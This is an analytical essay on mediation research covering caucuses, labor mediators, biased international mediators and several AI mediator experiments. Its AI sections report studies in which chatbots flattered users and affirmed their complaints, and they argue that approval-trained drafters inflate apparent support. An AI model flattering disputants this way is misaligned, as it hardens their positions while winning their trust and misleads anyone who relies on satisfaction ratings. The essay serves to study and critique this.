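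The Maryland researchers adjusted for how far each conflict had escalated before the session. That helps, but it can't account for a shouting match during the session that leads the mediator to separate the parents. Those parents might well leave grateful to the mediator but hopeless about each other, and the shouting, rather than the caucus, could have caused the hopelessness. Choosing at random which cases get a caucus would help show which was responsible. Mediators would understandably resist doing this with real families, but it is easy to do with software.

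### A mediator that only works in private

The Habermas Machine is an extreme form of caucusing, because its participants never deal with one another directly. Tessler and colleagues think this has some advantages. People may be more open about their real views when nobody is there to disapprove, and the system doesn't need to tell the group who wrote what.

The software offers only a limited form of caucus, because it doesn't prompt participants to explain why the cross must stay or what would make moving it bearable. It also shares a weakness of caucuses, since opponents can't respond to what a participant writes.

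Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet have little opportunity to build trust or empathy. They leave open whether a good proposal needs either, and whether people will accept it and carry it out in the long run without them. Trust and empathy may not matter for a paragraph about the voting age. But if the town agrees to move the cross by May 1, the veterans have to trust the council to put up the stone, and a well-written text gives them little reason to do so.

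After the experiments, participants mostly said they had influenced the result, and they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. They often said they had learned about other people's views. These answers are encouraging, but they are about the process, which Maryland's parents also rated well. They don't show whether anyone left more willing to work with the other side.

An AI mediator can let people talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of an AI moderator on Stanford University's platform for online group discussions. Participants rated those discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators, including on whether they had learned about people very different from themselves.

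### Preparing each side with a chatbot

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* describes software that holds the kind of early private meeting that did well in the Netherlands. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% of those in civil cases and 61% of those in family cases had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session.

In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student spent eight to ten minutes with a mediator, which was the AI for 20 students and a human professional for the other 18. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale for the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 for the human mediators.

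In the transcripts, the AI affirmed what people said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators, a difference that did not show up in the trust ratings. Some students complained that the AI was "too positive". Students' ratings of how important each issue was to them rose by an average of 0.20 points after they talked to the AI, and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a human. The human mediators seem to have weakened students' attachment to their demands, while the AI, if anything, strengthened it. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few students and no direct test of whether affirmation was the cause. But it is the sort of harm one would expect when a party complains about its opponent in a private meeting and the mediator keeps agreeing.

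A second program already checked each message before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6%. A single "that's reasonable" is harmless, and the program didn't track how many the AI had already sent. For a second experiment, with 22 students, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what the roommates might think. They also made the checker stricter. After these changes, affirmation fell to 16.8%.

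Trust in the mediator still went up, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. The sample was too small to say whether people trusted the blunter version less. If they did, tuning the system for trust would tend to make it flatter people again. The experiment also ended before any negotiation began, so it can't show whether either version would have helped the roommates agree.

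### An AI mediator with everyone in the room

Mediators hold private meetings partly to learn what each side cares about most. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* gave mediators this information without such meetings. In the dispute, a buyer said he or she had received the wrong basketball jersey. Before the discussion, each side divided 100 points among the refund, the reviews that the buyer and seller had posted about each other, and an apology. The mediator could see both sides' points but spoke only in the shared chat.

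The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's bad review taken down. The average buyer gave 57 to the refund and 14 to keeping the review. If the seller refuses a refund and the review stays up, the seller scores 39 and the buyer 14. If the seller pays half the refund and the buyer removes the review, the seller scores about 50 and the buyer about 29. A mediator who sees both sides' points can suggest that swap immediately, but the seller and buyer would each have to reveal their priorities to find it themselves.

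The researchers compared 55 disputes with an AI mediator, 50 with an untrained human mediator and 59 with none. Negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in. It didn't fall significantly after a human mediator stepped in. In Buffalo, tempers cooled when the mediator separated people, but the AI could get some of the same effect with both sides present. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched those of human judges moderately well on anger and not at all on fear.

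Calmer messages didn't clearly lead to more deals. Sellers and buyers failed to agree in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human and 54% with neither, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Because the buyer was also an AI in every case, the experiment can show that a person calmed down, but it can show little about whether two people would think better of each other afterwards. The sellers also had a financial reason to state their priorities truthfully, because their bonus depended on those priorities. The veterans' association would have no such reason and might well put all 100 points on the cross.

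### Thinking alone, then talking together

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a private conversation meant to prepare people for a joint one. Before discussions in groups of three, they randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes talking with a chatbot, to spend the same time answering similar questions in writing, or to watch an irrelevant video. The topics were facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and federal money for public broadcasting.

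The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral and not to supply conclusions. It asked people what they thought, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. This resembles a caucus meant to build trust much more than one in which the mediator tries to persuade a side to accept a draft.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, in which members gave more careful reasons and tried harder to find agreement. About 62% of these groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video (d = 0.31, where *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). The whole benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. This suggests that the questions helped only when something could respond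 to the answers.

Before the discussion, chatbot users also reported understanding their opponents' reasons a little better than video watchers did (d = 0.16), but this advantage had mostly disappeared by the end. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot had given people part of what a real discussion offers, and that the other groups caught up once they started talking.

Opinions within groups also moved closer together during the discussion. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their starting opinions, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed them further than ordinary discussion would have.

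Random assignment makes this study much better evidence about cause than the court studies. One weakness is that Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might favour the style of argument it encourages. The researchers checked a sample of 108 messages against human judgement and found good agreement. The participants were also anonymous strangers typing about national policy, who didn't have to deal with each other afterwards as people involved in a court case might.

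### Could good ratings hide the damage?

The Maryland parents thought well of the mediator but lost confidence in each other. An AI mediator could easily have the same effect, because developers often train chatbots on what users like, and people tend to like being agreed with. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it flatters users or sides with them too readily.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments on conflicts between people. Participants who read a sycophantic model's response were 28% less willing to try to repair the conflict than those who read a more balanced response. In live chats, the reduction was 10%. Yet in both experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. An exploratory analysis suggested that the sycophantic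 model less often encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports more reassuring evidence from 1,099 people who each had a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one, and were just as able to take that person's perspective. But with longer use, people with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. In a separate test, people who preferred the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred a more challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

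Each of these chatbots was talking to one person, not mediating between that person and an opponent. A system that has to write a text both sides will accept has some reason not to agree with everything it hears, but it could still flatter each side during the interviews, so that they are disappointed only when they read the draft. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-on-one coaching carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

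Ratings of the mediator are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. In Maryland's small-claims cases, participants gave an average of 4.33 out of 5 to the statement that the mediator had treated them with respect, and 3.30 to the statement that the other person had listened to them. Most mediators will score well on the first statement whatever they do. The score on the second is a better indication of whether the parties could manage without a mediator.

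The town could run a randomized test that human mediators would resist. It would give every resident the same AI interviewer, then randomly choose half of them to see a draft agreement right away and bring the other half together to talk before seeing one. Before and after, it would ask everyone whether they could work with the people on the other side. A year later, it would check whether the stone was up and the churchyard gate was open.

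## How hard should a mediator push for a settlement?

After meeting privately with each side, a mediator often knows more about a possible deal than either side does. She can write it up and urge them to accept it, or she can keep asking questions until they propose something like it themselves. Labor mediators do both, and researchers have studied the results in real contract disputes.

### From the first notice to a tentative agreement

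An American union or private employer that wants to change or renew a contract must notify FMCS, the federal mediation service, which then opens a case. A mediator usually gets the case about 30 days before the old contract expires and checks occasionally on the talks. She steps in if the two sides get stuck and ask for her, according to *The Mediator's Taxonomy of People in Mediation* (1977), for which Kolb interviewed ten mediators and watched two mediations.

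The mediator starts with a joint session, in which the union and the employer agree on which issues are in dispute. Then she puts them in separate rooms and tries to find out what terms each would accept. Kolb quotes a 1968 New Yorker profile that calls "what will you settle for?" the dirtiest question in bargaining, although a mediator has to know the answer. Instead of asking it directly, she asks about everything else and infers the answer from what is left.

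Next she tries to put together a package of concessions from both sides. She may convert demands into dollars, mention what similar employers have agreed to, or suggest trades. She often does this with one spokesperson from each side, sometimes off the record, so that either can drop an idea without having formally offered it. Mediators therefore try to learn early whether a spokesperson has the authority to close a deal. Even an experienced labor lawyer is little help if his committee won't let him compromise.

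If the spokespeople agree, they have a tentative agreement, and the union's members vote on it.

FMCS provides its mediators for free. In the 2024 fiscal year they worked on 2,318 contract disputes, of which 93.5% settled, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The Trump administration’s short-sighted attacks on the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service*. Nobody knows how many would have settled anyway. In March 2025, the Trump administration told the agency, which had about 200 employees, to keep five mediators and roughly eight other staff. That November, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the executive order behind the cuts, and in December a judge in Manhattan threw out the agency's limits on which disputes it would mediate, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Vacates Trump Policy Curbing Labor Mediation Services* (2025) reported. But many mediators had already left for other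 jobs, and by February 2026 the agency had 58, about a third of the earlier number.

### Dealmakers and orchestrators

In her early interviews, Kolb described both federal and state mediators as problem solvers, but she found a sharper difference when she watched more of them at work. For *Roles Mediators Play* (1981), she observed 31 sessions run by mediators from one state agency and one field office of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service. The state mediators acted as dealmakers, who put together a package and sold it to both sides. The federal mediators acted as orchestrators, who organised the process and left more of the bargaining to the union and the employer. Each group also described its own work this way.

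Kolb thought the agencies themselves best explained the difference, through their histories and how they trained newcomers, who learned mostly by apprenticeship. Some of the contrast may also have come from their caseloads, since state agencies took many of the disputes involving teachers and other public employees. If Kolb is right, how hard mediators push depends partly on who trained them, and a union could get a very different mediator by calling a different office.

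### The mediator's proposal

Late in a negotiation, a mediator can help by proposing terms for each side to accept or reject privately. Suppose a union publicly demands a 5% raise but would take 3.5%, and the employer publicly offers 3% but would pay 4%. Neither wants to move first, so the mediator proposes 3.75%. If both sides tell her privately that they accept, they have a deal. Otherwise she announces only that there is no deal.

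| Union's answer | Employer's answer | Result | What the union learns | What the employer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Deal | Employer accepted | Union accepted |
| Yes | No | No deal | Employer refused | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No deal | Nothing | Union refused |
| No | No | No deal | Nothing | Nothing |

A side that rejects the proposal never finds out whether the other side accepted it. If the union accepts and the employer refuses, the employer can't treat 3.75% as the union's new demand and bargain down from there. Accepting is therefore much safer than offering the same concession directly to the other side.

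The method doesn't remove every reason to hold out. If the employer expects the mediator to return next week with 3.6%, it may refuse 3.75% even though it is willing to pay that much. Both sides have to believe that this is her only proposal.

*Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) analysed one mediator's notes on more than 400 employment disputes, such as claims of discrimination or wrongful dismissal. She made a proposal in about 90% of them, and Wissler reports that those cases were more likely to settle. But she made none when she thought the parties could settle by themselves or were very far apart. The remaining 10% are therefore a poor comparison group, because they mix the easiest cases with the least promising ones.

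### Which disputes can a mediator settle?

In the 1970s, New York changed how it resolved contract disputes between cities and their police officers or firefighters. An outside fact-finder had previously recommended terms, but the new law let an arbitrator impose them. This might have ruined mediation, because a union that expects an arbitrator to split the difference has good reason to save its concessions for arbitration.

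Kochan and Jick (1978), in *Public Sector Mediation Process*, compared negotiations under the two laws. They measured whether mediation produced a settlement, what share of the issues it resolved, and how much the parties moved or held back. The change in the law had a marginal effect on settlement in small and medium-sized cities and little or none in larger ones. The reasons for the deadlock and the mediator's strategy mattered more. Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009) returned to these disputes in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* and found that mediation was still working well between 1995 and 2007, and that the parties relied on arbitration considerably less than they had at first.

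*Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict* (Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift, 2002) summarizes research showing that mediation is generally less effective when the conflict is intense or one side has internal problems, such as an unskilled negotiator. A mediator can help when there are terms both sides would accept but they can't find them. She can do much less if a union's president and its bargaining committee want different things, because reaching a deal with one doesn't secure the other's agreement.

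Posthuma and his colleagues surveyed 149 union and management representatives after public-sector disputes to see whether the right tactic depends on the obstacle to settlement. When the parties were inflexible, mediators who pressed them tended to get better results, although the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). Mediators who discussed alternatives with inflexible parties, such as other settlements or the downsides of disagreement, got worse results (p < 0.05). The researchers suggest that this discussion made people defend their positions and become more attached to them. In the town, a resident who believes the cross must stay might react the same way to hearing what other towns have done.

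Posthuma and colleagues tested 15 such combinations of tactic and obstacle, so one or two would probably have passed the looser threshold by chance. They measured success with a rating by the negotiators, which combined whether the dispute had settled with whether the agreement was clear, lasting and the negotiators' own.

### Pressing, recommending and asking

Wissler's review for the American Bar Association distinguishes among mediators who pressed the parties, those who recommended a settlement, and those who drew out the parties' own solutions. The table below shows how many studies found each result. A study with mixed findings appears in more than one column.

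| What the mediator did | Less settlement | No difference | More settlement | Worse views or relations | No difference | Better views or relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressed the parties | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Recommended a particular settlement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Asked for the parties' own solutions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Pressure can produce settlements. In the disputes Kochan and Jick studied, more aggressive mediators generally resolved more of the issues, and the parties held back fewer concessions. But the study's "aggressive" mediators also suggested compromises and helped negotiators save face, so pressure may not fully explain the results. In lawsuits, mediators who pressed the parties got more settlements than those who stayed neutral and offered no views, but fewer than those who gave a balanced assessment of each side's case.

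The same message can also affect the two sides differently. Karim and Pegnetter (1983), in *Mediator Strategies and Qualities and Mediation Effectiveness*, studied 95 disputes over teachers' contracts in Iowa, where the law didn't allow strikes. When mediators talked about the downsides of continued disagreement, management negotiators were more likely to settle and union negotiators were less likely to. Perhaps the union negotiators heard it as a threat. A later study found that such talk helped with unions but made no difference with management, so a mediator can't rely on either pattern.

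Pressure from mediators may cause less harm than it appears to. In neighbourhood disputes, mediators who pushed harder got fewer settlements, and the parties achieved less of what they wanted, but the researchers attributed both the pushing and the failure to stubborn people. The effect on people's opinions is harder to explain away, because almost every study that looked for one found either no effect or a bad one.

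People can resent a mediator's recommendation, even though it is gentler than pressure. In lawsuits, parties whose mediator recommended a particular settlement felt more pressured and thought the process was less fair. When the mediator suggested several options, parties also felt more pressured but didn't think the process was less fair. Their lawyers thought it was fairer in that case, perhaps because lawyers are used to hearing proposals they can turn down.

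A mediator's recommendations may help most when negotiators have to answer to someone else. In one simulated labor dispute, mediators either suggested a compromise, taught the negotiators to paraphrase each other, or called a break. Both the suggestion and the paraphrasing lesson produced more agreements than the break when negotiators were accountable to constituents, but the mediator's approach made no difference otherwise.

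Mediators in Maryland custody cases had the best record when they elicited solutions from the parents, which the Maryland Judiciary defined as asking for ideas, summarising them, and asking how they might work. The more a mediator did this, the more likely parents were to reach an agreement, to say that the other parent had listened, and to think they could work together. Mediators who mostly offered their own opinions and solutions had no measurable effect. When mediators directed the parents, for instance by arguing for one parent's idea, the parents felt less respected and filed more hostile motions over the following months.

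In Maryland's small-claims cases, people whose mediators asked for their ideas were more likely to settle and less likely to return to court within a year to enforce the result. When mediators offered their own opinions and solutions, people rated the session no worse at the time, but several months later they were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say it was working.

Only a handful of studies cover eliciting solutions, and the one on labor contracts found no effect on settlement. Maryland's measure may also overstate the mediators' effect. A mediator can summarise a parent's solution only if the parent has one, and parents who arrive with workable ideas are probably more likely to agree whatever the mediator does. The benefits in the custody cases had also faded from parents' answers six months later. Still, no study in the review found that asking people for their own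 solutions did harm.

### When members vote no

Ratification tests whether negotiators have their members' support. On 12 January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at several New York hospitals, mainly over how many patients each nurse had to look after. Mediators drew up a proposal for the NewYork-Presbyterian system, and the hospital accepted it on 8 February. The proposal offered the same 12% raise that nurses at two other hospital systems had won, but not the same power to enforce staffing levels. The union's bargaining committee at the hospital, made up of working nurses, rejected the proposal, but the union's president and executive director put it to a vote anyway. The executive director told members that they had "reached the end of negotiations".

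The nurses rejected the proposal by 3,099 votes to 867, or 78%, according to THE CITY's *NewYork-Presbyterian nurses reject contract by overwhelming margin* (2026). On the same day, nurses at the other hospitals approved their own contracts with 85% to 96% of the vote. On 20 February, the union and NewYork-Presbyterian announced a new deal, which the bargaining committee recommended, according to Labor Notes' *Striking Nurses Reach Tentative Deal at Manhattan’s Richest Hospital Complex*. The nurses ratified it the next day, according to the union's announcement, *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (NYSNA, 2026).

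The mediators had persuaded people who could call a vote but lacked the support to win it. The bargaining committee understood the members better, and a mediator who treated its objections as an obstacle would have ignored her best evidence of how the members would vote.

The answers also did not stay secret once thousands of people had to answer. After the vote, the hospital said publicly that it had accepted the proposal and would still honour it. The nurses then knew the least they could expect from the next round, which a confidential answer is supposed to conceal.

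When the nurses voted no, they had already gone a month without pay or health insurance and had no guarantee of a better offer, so the rejection is strong evidence that they disliked the deal. A yes vote is harder to interpret, since some nurses at the other hospitals may have disliked their contracts but needed to go back to work. Ratification shows that members prefer the agreement to continuing the dispute, but it doesn't show that they think the agreement is right.

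Negotiators still reach deals that their own members reject. In December 2026, about 83% of the members of a union of Portland city workers rejected a tentative deal that their negotiators had reached the day before, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026). The workers were in the fourth week of a strike, and the city was about to cut off their health coverage.

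### What an AI drafter learns to do

An AI drafter trained to maximise approval is much closer to a dealmaker than to an orchestrator. The Habermas Machine writes the whole text without asking participants how they would solve the problem. It can't threaten to walk out, as some labor mediators do, but its training favours wording that people are likely to approve. Participants almost never reported feeling pushed, but this is only mildly reassuring because people may not notice this kind of pressure.

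If Kolb was right that mediators learn their role from their agencies, an AI system learns its role from whatever its developers reward. Instead of rewarding approval, developers could score a system on how many workable ideas the residents came up with themselves, or on whether both sides were still keeping to the agreement a year later. The second measure would have detected the late disappointment in Maryland's small-claims cases. But it would give developers one result per agreement per year, while participants can rate thousands of paragraphs in a week.

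The developers' experiments also had no equivalent of the nurses' vote. The reward model's predictions of how everyone would vote can't serve as a check, because the system used the same predictions to select the text. Suppose sixteen drafts would each win 60% of the vote, and the model's predictions are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The draft with the highest prediction will appear to have about 69% support, because its prediction has the largest upward error. This overestimate grows as the system compares more drafts.

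Real people would have to vote, including people who hadn't helped to write the text. The ballot should also state what happens if the text fails. In the town, the cross would stay where it is and the lawsuit would probably go ahead. Without that information, residents would compare the agreement with whatever outcome they wished for.

The town would also need to count the two sides separately. Suppose 300 supporters of the cross and 200 opponents vote on a text. If 270 supporters and 20 opponents approve, it passes with 58%, even though nine out of ten opponents rejected it. A union vote doesn't have this problem, because the employer has to agree separately. The town could likewise require a majority on each side. It could also ask the AI system to write down its prediction for each side before the vote.

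## Does a mediator have to be neutral?

Most people would expect the town to pick a mediator who doesn't care where the cross ends up. The United Nations calls impartiality "a cornerstone of mediation" and warns that a process people see as biased can undermine progress. *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (Zartman, 2008) traces this view partly to scholars of labor mediation, who long treated neutrality as essential, and partly to the everyday picture of a mediator as someone who stands between two sides and belongs to neither.

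Governments that mediate in wars are rarely neutral. They have allies and rivals, and they usually care what the agreement says. Some succeed anyway, and a few scholars think they succeed because they are biased, meaning that they want an outcome closer to one side's preferences than to the other's.

### Mediators with something to gain

In 1965 India and Pakistan fought a war over Kashmir. The Soviet Union, which had supported India, offered to mediate, and Pakistan accepted. Zartman and Touval (1985) explain in *International Mediation* that Pakistan thought the Soviets wanted better relations with it and were worried about its growing ties with China. Pakistan also thought the Soviets were close enough to India to bring it into an agreement. At Tashkent in January 1966, both countries agreed to pull their forces back to the pre-war lines, though neither strengthened its claim to Kashmir.

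Drawing on five case studies of disputes and three of international organisations, Zartman and Touval argue that mediation takes so much effort, and puts a government's reputation at such risk, that governments seldom do it without an interest of their own, such as keeping a rival out of the region. The parties know this, and they accept a mediator who seems able to get them a tolerable outcome. Being close to the other side can make a mediator more acceptable. The United States accepted Algeria as a mediator over the American hostages in Tehran because Algerian officials could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader. African nationalists in Rhodesia suspected that Britain and the United States sympathised with the white minority government, which made the two countries promising mediators because they might be able to get that government to agree.

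Powerful mediators can also change what a settlement is worth. Henry Kissinger offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers, and the Soviet Union threatened to shift its support away from India in the UN Security Council. But Zartman and Touval found that most of a mediator's leverage came from the parties' own need for a way out, a need the mediator can point out but can't create. A research review in EBA (2017), a report from Sweden's expert group on foreign aid, notes that more coercive mediation has produced faster agreements but, by some accounts, has sometimes made peace less lasting.

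A mediator that favors one side still has to treat both fairly during the talks. Zartman distinguishes a mediator's past ties from its present conduct, and says the parties still expect it to carry messages honestly and look for terms that benefit both of them. *Culture in the mediation of international disputes* cites laboratory evidence that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, particularly when it acts even-handedly.

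Zartman and Touval worked mainly from successful mediations, so their cases show that biased mediators can succeed but not how often they do. Zartman's later article covers some failures, including the Cyprus talks. Turkey thought the European Union and, to a lesser extent, the UN leaned toward the Greek side. It tolerated this bias and expected them to persuade the Greek Cypriots to agree. They couldn't, because the EU had already granted Cyprus membership without making it conditional on a settlement and had nothing left to offer.

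### Why a friend's warning is easier to believe

Mediators often warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that the side being warned has no reason to believe the mediator unless she is biased in its favor.

The courthouse dispute can illustrate his argument, if we set aside the people who hold the cross sacred and suppose that each outcome has a price. Party A, the veterans' association, can accept a compromise worth 60 to it, in which the cross moves and the names of the dead stay on the lawn. Or it can demand 100, with the cross staying where it is. Party B, the residents who want the cross gone, might then sue, which would leave A with 20 after legal fees and a probable defeat. B might also give up. A thinks the chance of a lawsuit is 0.3, so demanding everything is worth

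0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

to A on average. That is more than 60, so A makes the demand. It would prefer the compromise only if it thought the chance of a lawsuit was above one half.

Now suppose a mediator has talked to B's lawyer and looked at B's bank balance, and can tell whether B will sue with 80% accuracy. In 100 disputes like this one, her information would turn out as follows:

| | B would sue | B would give up | Total |
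| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her information points to a lawsuit | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Her information points to B giving up | 6 | 56 | 62 |

If she reports honestly and A believes her, everyone gains. In the 38 cases where she warns of a lawsuit, the chance of one is 63% (24 in 38), so A takes the compromise. In the other 62, the chance is about 10%, so A demands everything. A's average result rises from 76 to 80, and the number of lawsuits falls from 30 to 6.

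But A has to consider whether the mediator would be honest. Suppose she cares only about preventing a lawsuit. When her information suggests that B will give up, saying so would lead A to demand everything, with a 10% risk of a lawsuit. A false warning would reduce that risk to zero, so she has a reason to say "they will sue" in all 100 cases. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from her warning and makes its demand anyway. The result is 76 points and 30 lawsuits, the same as without a mediator. A mediator who favours B would also give the same warning every time, and A would ignore her too.

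A mediator who shares A's gains, by contrast, wants A to know when B will probably give up. An honest report is then worth 92 to A on average, while a false warning of a lawsuit is worth only 60. If she does warn of a lawsuit, A can take it seriously, because she would have been glad to report that B would probably give up.

The mediator doesn't need to be very biased toward A. Suppose she would lose 50 points in a lawsuit. A false warning saves her about 5 of those points on average and makes A lose 32, so she stays honest as long as each point A gains is worth at least 0.15 points to her. If she would lose 500 points in a lawsuit, the figure rises to 1.5. The more a mediator dreads failure, the more she has to care about A before A can trust her. Her bias also has an upper limit, because a mediator who is too opposed to concessions would hide a real danger from A. Kydd describes such a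 mediator as "more royalist than the king".

Kydd's own model lets A choose any offer between a full concession and none, but the reasoning is the same. It also explains why the mediator can't just ask B whether it will sue. B would say yes whatever its plans, just as it would to A. The mediator has to find out some other way, and Kydd thinks good mediators are rare because the people who know B well enough to judge its intentions have often come to sympathise with it.

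### The Falklands and Kosovo

Kydd begins with two warnings. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, that the British would fight if there was no settlement and that the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig admitted in his memoirs that he sympathized with the British, although he had tried to act impartially because he believed an honest broker must be neutral. The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if it had been false.

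By June 1999 NATO had been bombing Serbia for months over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians. Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. According to a Russian source, Milošević heard that "he needed to take a ground attack seriously". He accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd thinks Russia's warning was believable in a way that Haig's was not, because Russia had sided with Serbia.

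Neither man was neutral. Haig leaned toward the opponent of the government he was warning, and few people would expect that to work. These cases don't test the surprising part of Kydd's theory, which is that a mediator with no preference would have failed as Haig did. They also differ in that Milošević was already under heavy bombing when he was warned, while Galtieri was warned about a war that hadn't started. Kydd mentions in a footnote that another scholar, Andrew Stigler, disputes his reading of Kosovo, arguing that Russia was no longer aligned with Milošević and that the threat of invasion wasn't important.

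### What the model leaves out

Kydd acknowledges that his model is narrow. It covers a single issue and only one of a mediator's tasks, telling a party how determined its opponent is. Real mediators also write proposals, control the agenda and flatter people, and powerful ones offer rewards and make threats. A neutral mediator may still write an excellent draft even if the parties don't believe her when she predicts a lawsuit.

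Adding a second issue can change the result. Kydd notes that a mediator might agree with A on one issue and with B on another. In the town, such a mediator could be a local historian who wants the names of the dead on the courthouse lawn and thinks the cross belongs in a churchyard. Each side would have some reason to believe her on the issue where she shares its view.

The model's mediator also does the job only once, so she has no reputation to protect. Religious leaders and other local figures who mediate have to go on living with the parties. In *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), Isak Svensson argues that bluffing would therefore hurt them, and that they know more than outsiders about what each side will do. He found that these insiders raised the chance of a settlement in civil wars, but also that they tended to choose the easiest conflicts.

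Other theorists changed the assumptions and reached different conclusions. A 2006 model by Robert Rauchhaus predicted that impartial mediators would generally do better than biased ones. *Biased Mediation*, a 2024 working paper, concludes that parties will accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too great, and that she can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Because the theories disagree, the argument has to be based on what mediators have achieved.

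### Evidence from peace agreements

Earlier research gives Kydd some support. Christopher Gelpi studied crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a government trying to change the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. This is what one would expect if mediators succeed by getting their friends to concede. However, many of these mediators were great powers, which could have used rewards and threats rather than believable warnings.

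Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, examined what mediated agreements contain, using data on 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. He expected neutral mediators, who get involved mainly to end the war, to rush toward a deal at the expense of its quality. He expected biased mediators to take more care to protect their own side or to use their influence to make it give something up. As he expected, agreements that biased mediators had worked on were more likely to provide for power-sharing, security guarantees from outside countries, and justice after the war.

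Mediators who favoured the rebels tended to produce political power-sharing and outside guarantees, while those who favoured the government tended to produce regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side. In separate work on civil wars between 1989 and 2003, Svensson found that mediators who leaned toward the government were especially good at getting a settlement. He thinks this is because governments fear that rebels will exploit the recognition and power a deal gives them, and a friendly mediator can ease that fear.

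These results concern what agreements say, but a power-sharing clause may never take effect. An essay in E-International Relations criticises scholars who favour biased mediators for judging success almost entirely by the deals those mediators produce. Some of the clauses are also open to dispute. Svensson himself notes that an amnesty may help end a war but let human rights abusers go free.

Selection is also a problem here, as it was with caucuses. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that outsiders who are likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. His argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. If he is right, the mediators in Svensson's data are a poor sample of those the parties could have had, and we can infer little from the biased mediators' better results about what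 a well-chosen neutral mediator could do. But Beber supports his claim about bias with qualitative evidence, so his paper gives more reason to doubt the statistics than to conclude that biased mediators are less effective.

A mediation team can also include mediators who favour each side. Nearly half of the attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, according to Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*. She found that a team was more likely to get an agreement when it included one mediator who favoured the government and another who favoured the rebels, although this held only for small teams. *Leanings and Dealings* reports a similar result for international organisations that mediated in civil wars from 1975 to 2004. Organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict.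 Balanced teams seem to have had an advantage over neutral mediators even though both are equally fair to the two sides, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that a mediator should be neutral.

Staying neutral can be difficult when one side is much weaker. During Sri Lanka's civil war, Norway helped the Tamil Tigers, the rebel group, build an organisation that could take part in peace talks. Svensson thinks the help was necessary, but it made Norway look partial to the rebels in the view of the Sinhalese majority. Treating the government and the rebels identically, however, could have weakened the rebels further. The town's mediator would face a small version of this problem if the veterans had a lawyer and the other residents did not.

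### Making a neutral mediator honest

In Kydd's model, a neutral mediator lies because she faces no penalty for lying. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds a penalty to the model. A mediator who sends a false message may be found out, and the penalty is larger the further the message was from the truth.

In the courthouse example, the neutral mediator gains about 5 points on average from a false warning. If she would lose 20 points in reputation by being exposed, a 25% chance of exposure is enough to keep her honest. A can then believe her, even though she doesn't care where the cross goes.

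Crescenzi and colleagues argue that democracies' false claims are more likely to be exposed because they have a free press, and that exposure is more likely for everyone when there are more democracies and international organisations. Their example is American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Journalists and inspectors exposed these as false, and a Syrian ambassador later cited the US government's record of fabrication when he dismissed its claim that North Korea had helped Syria with a reactor.

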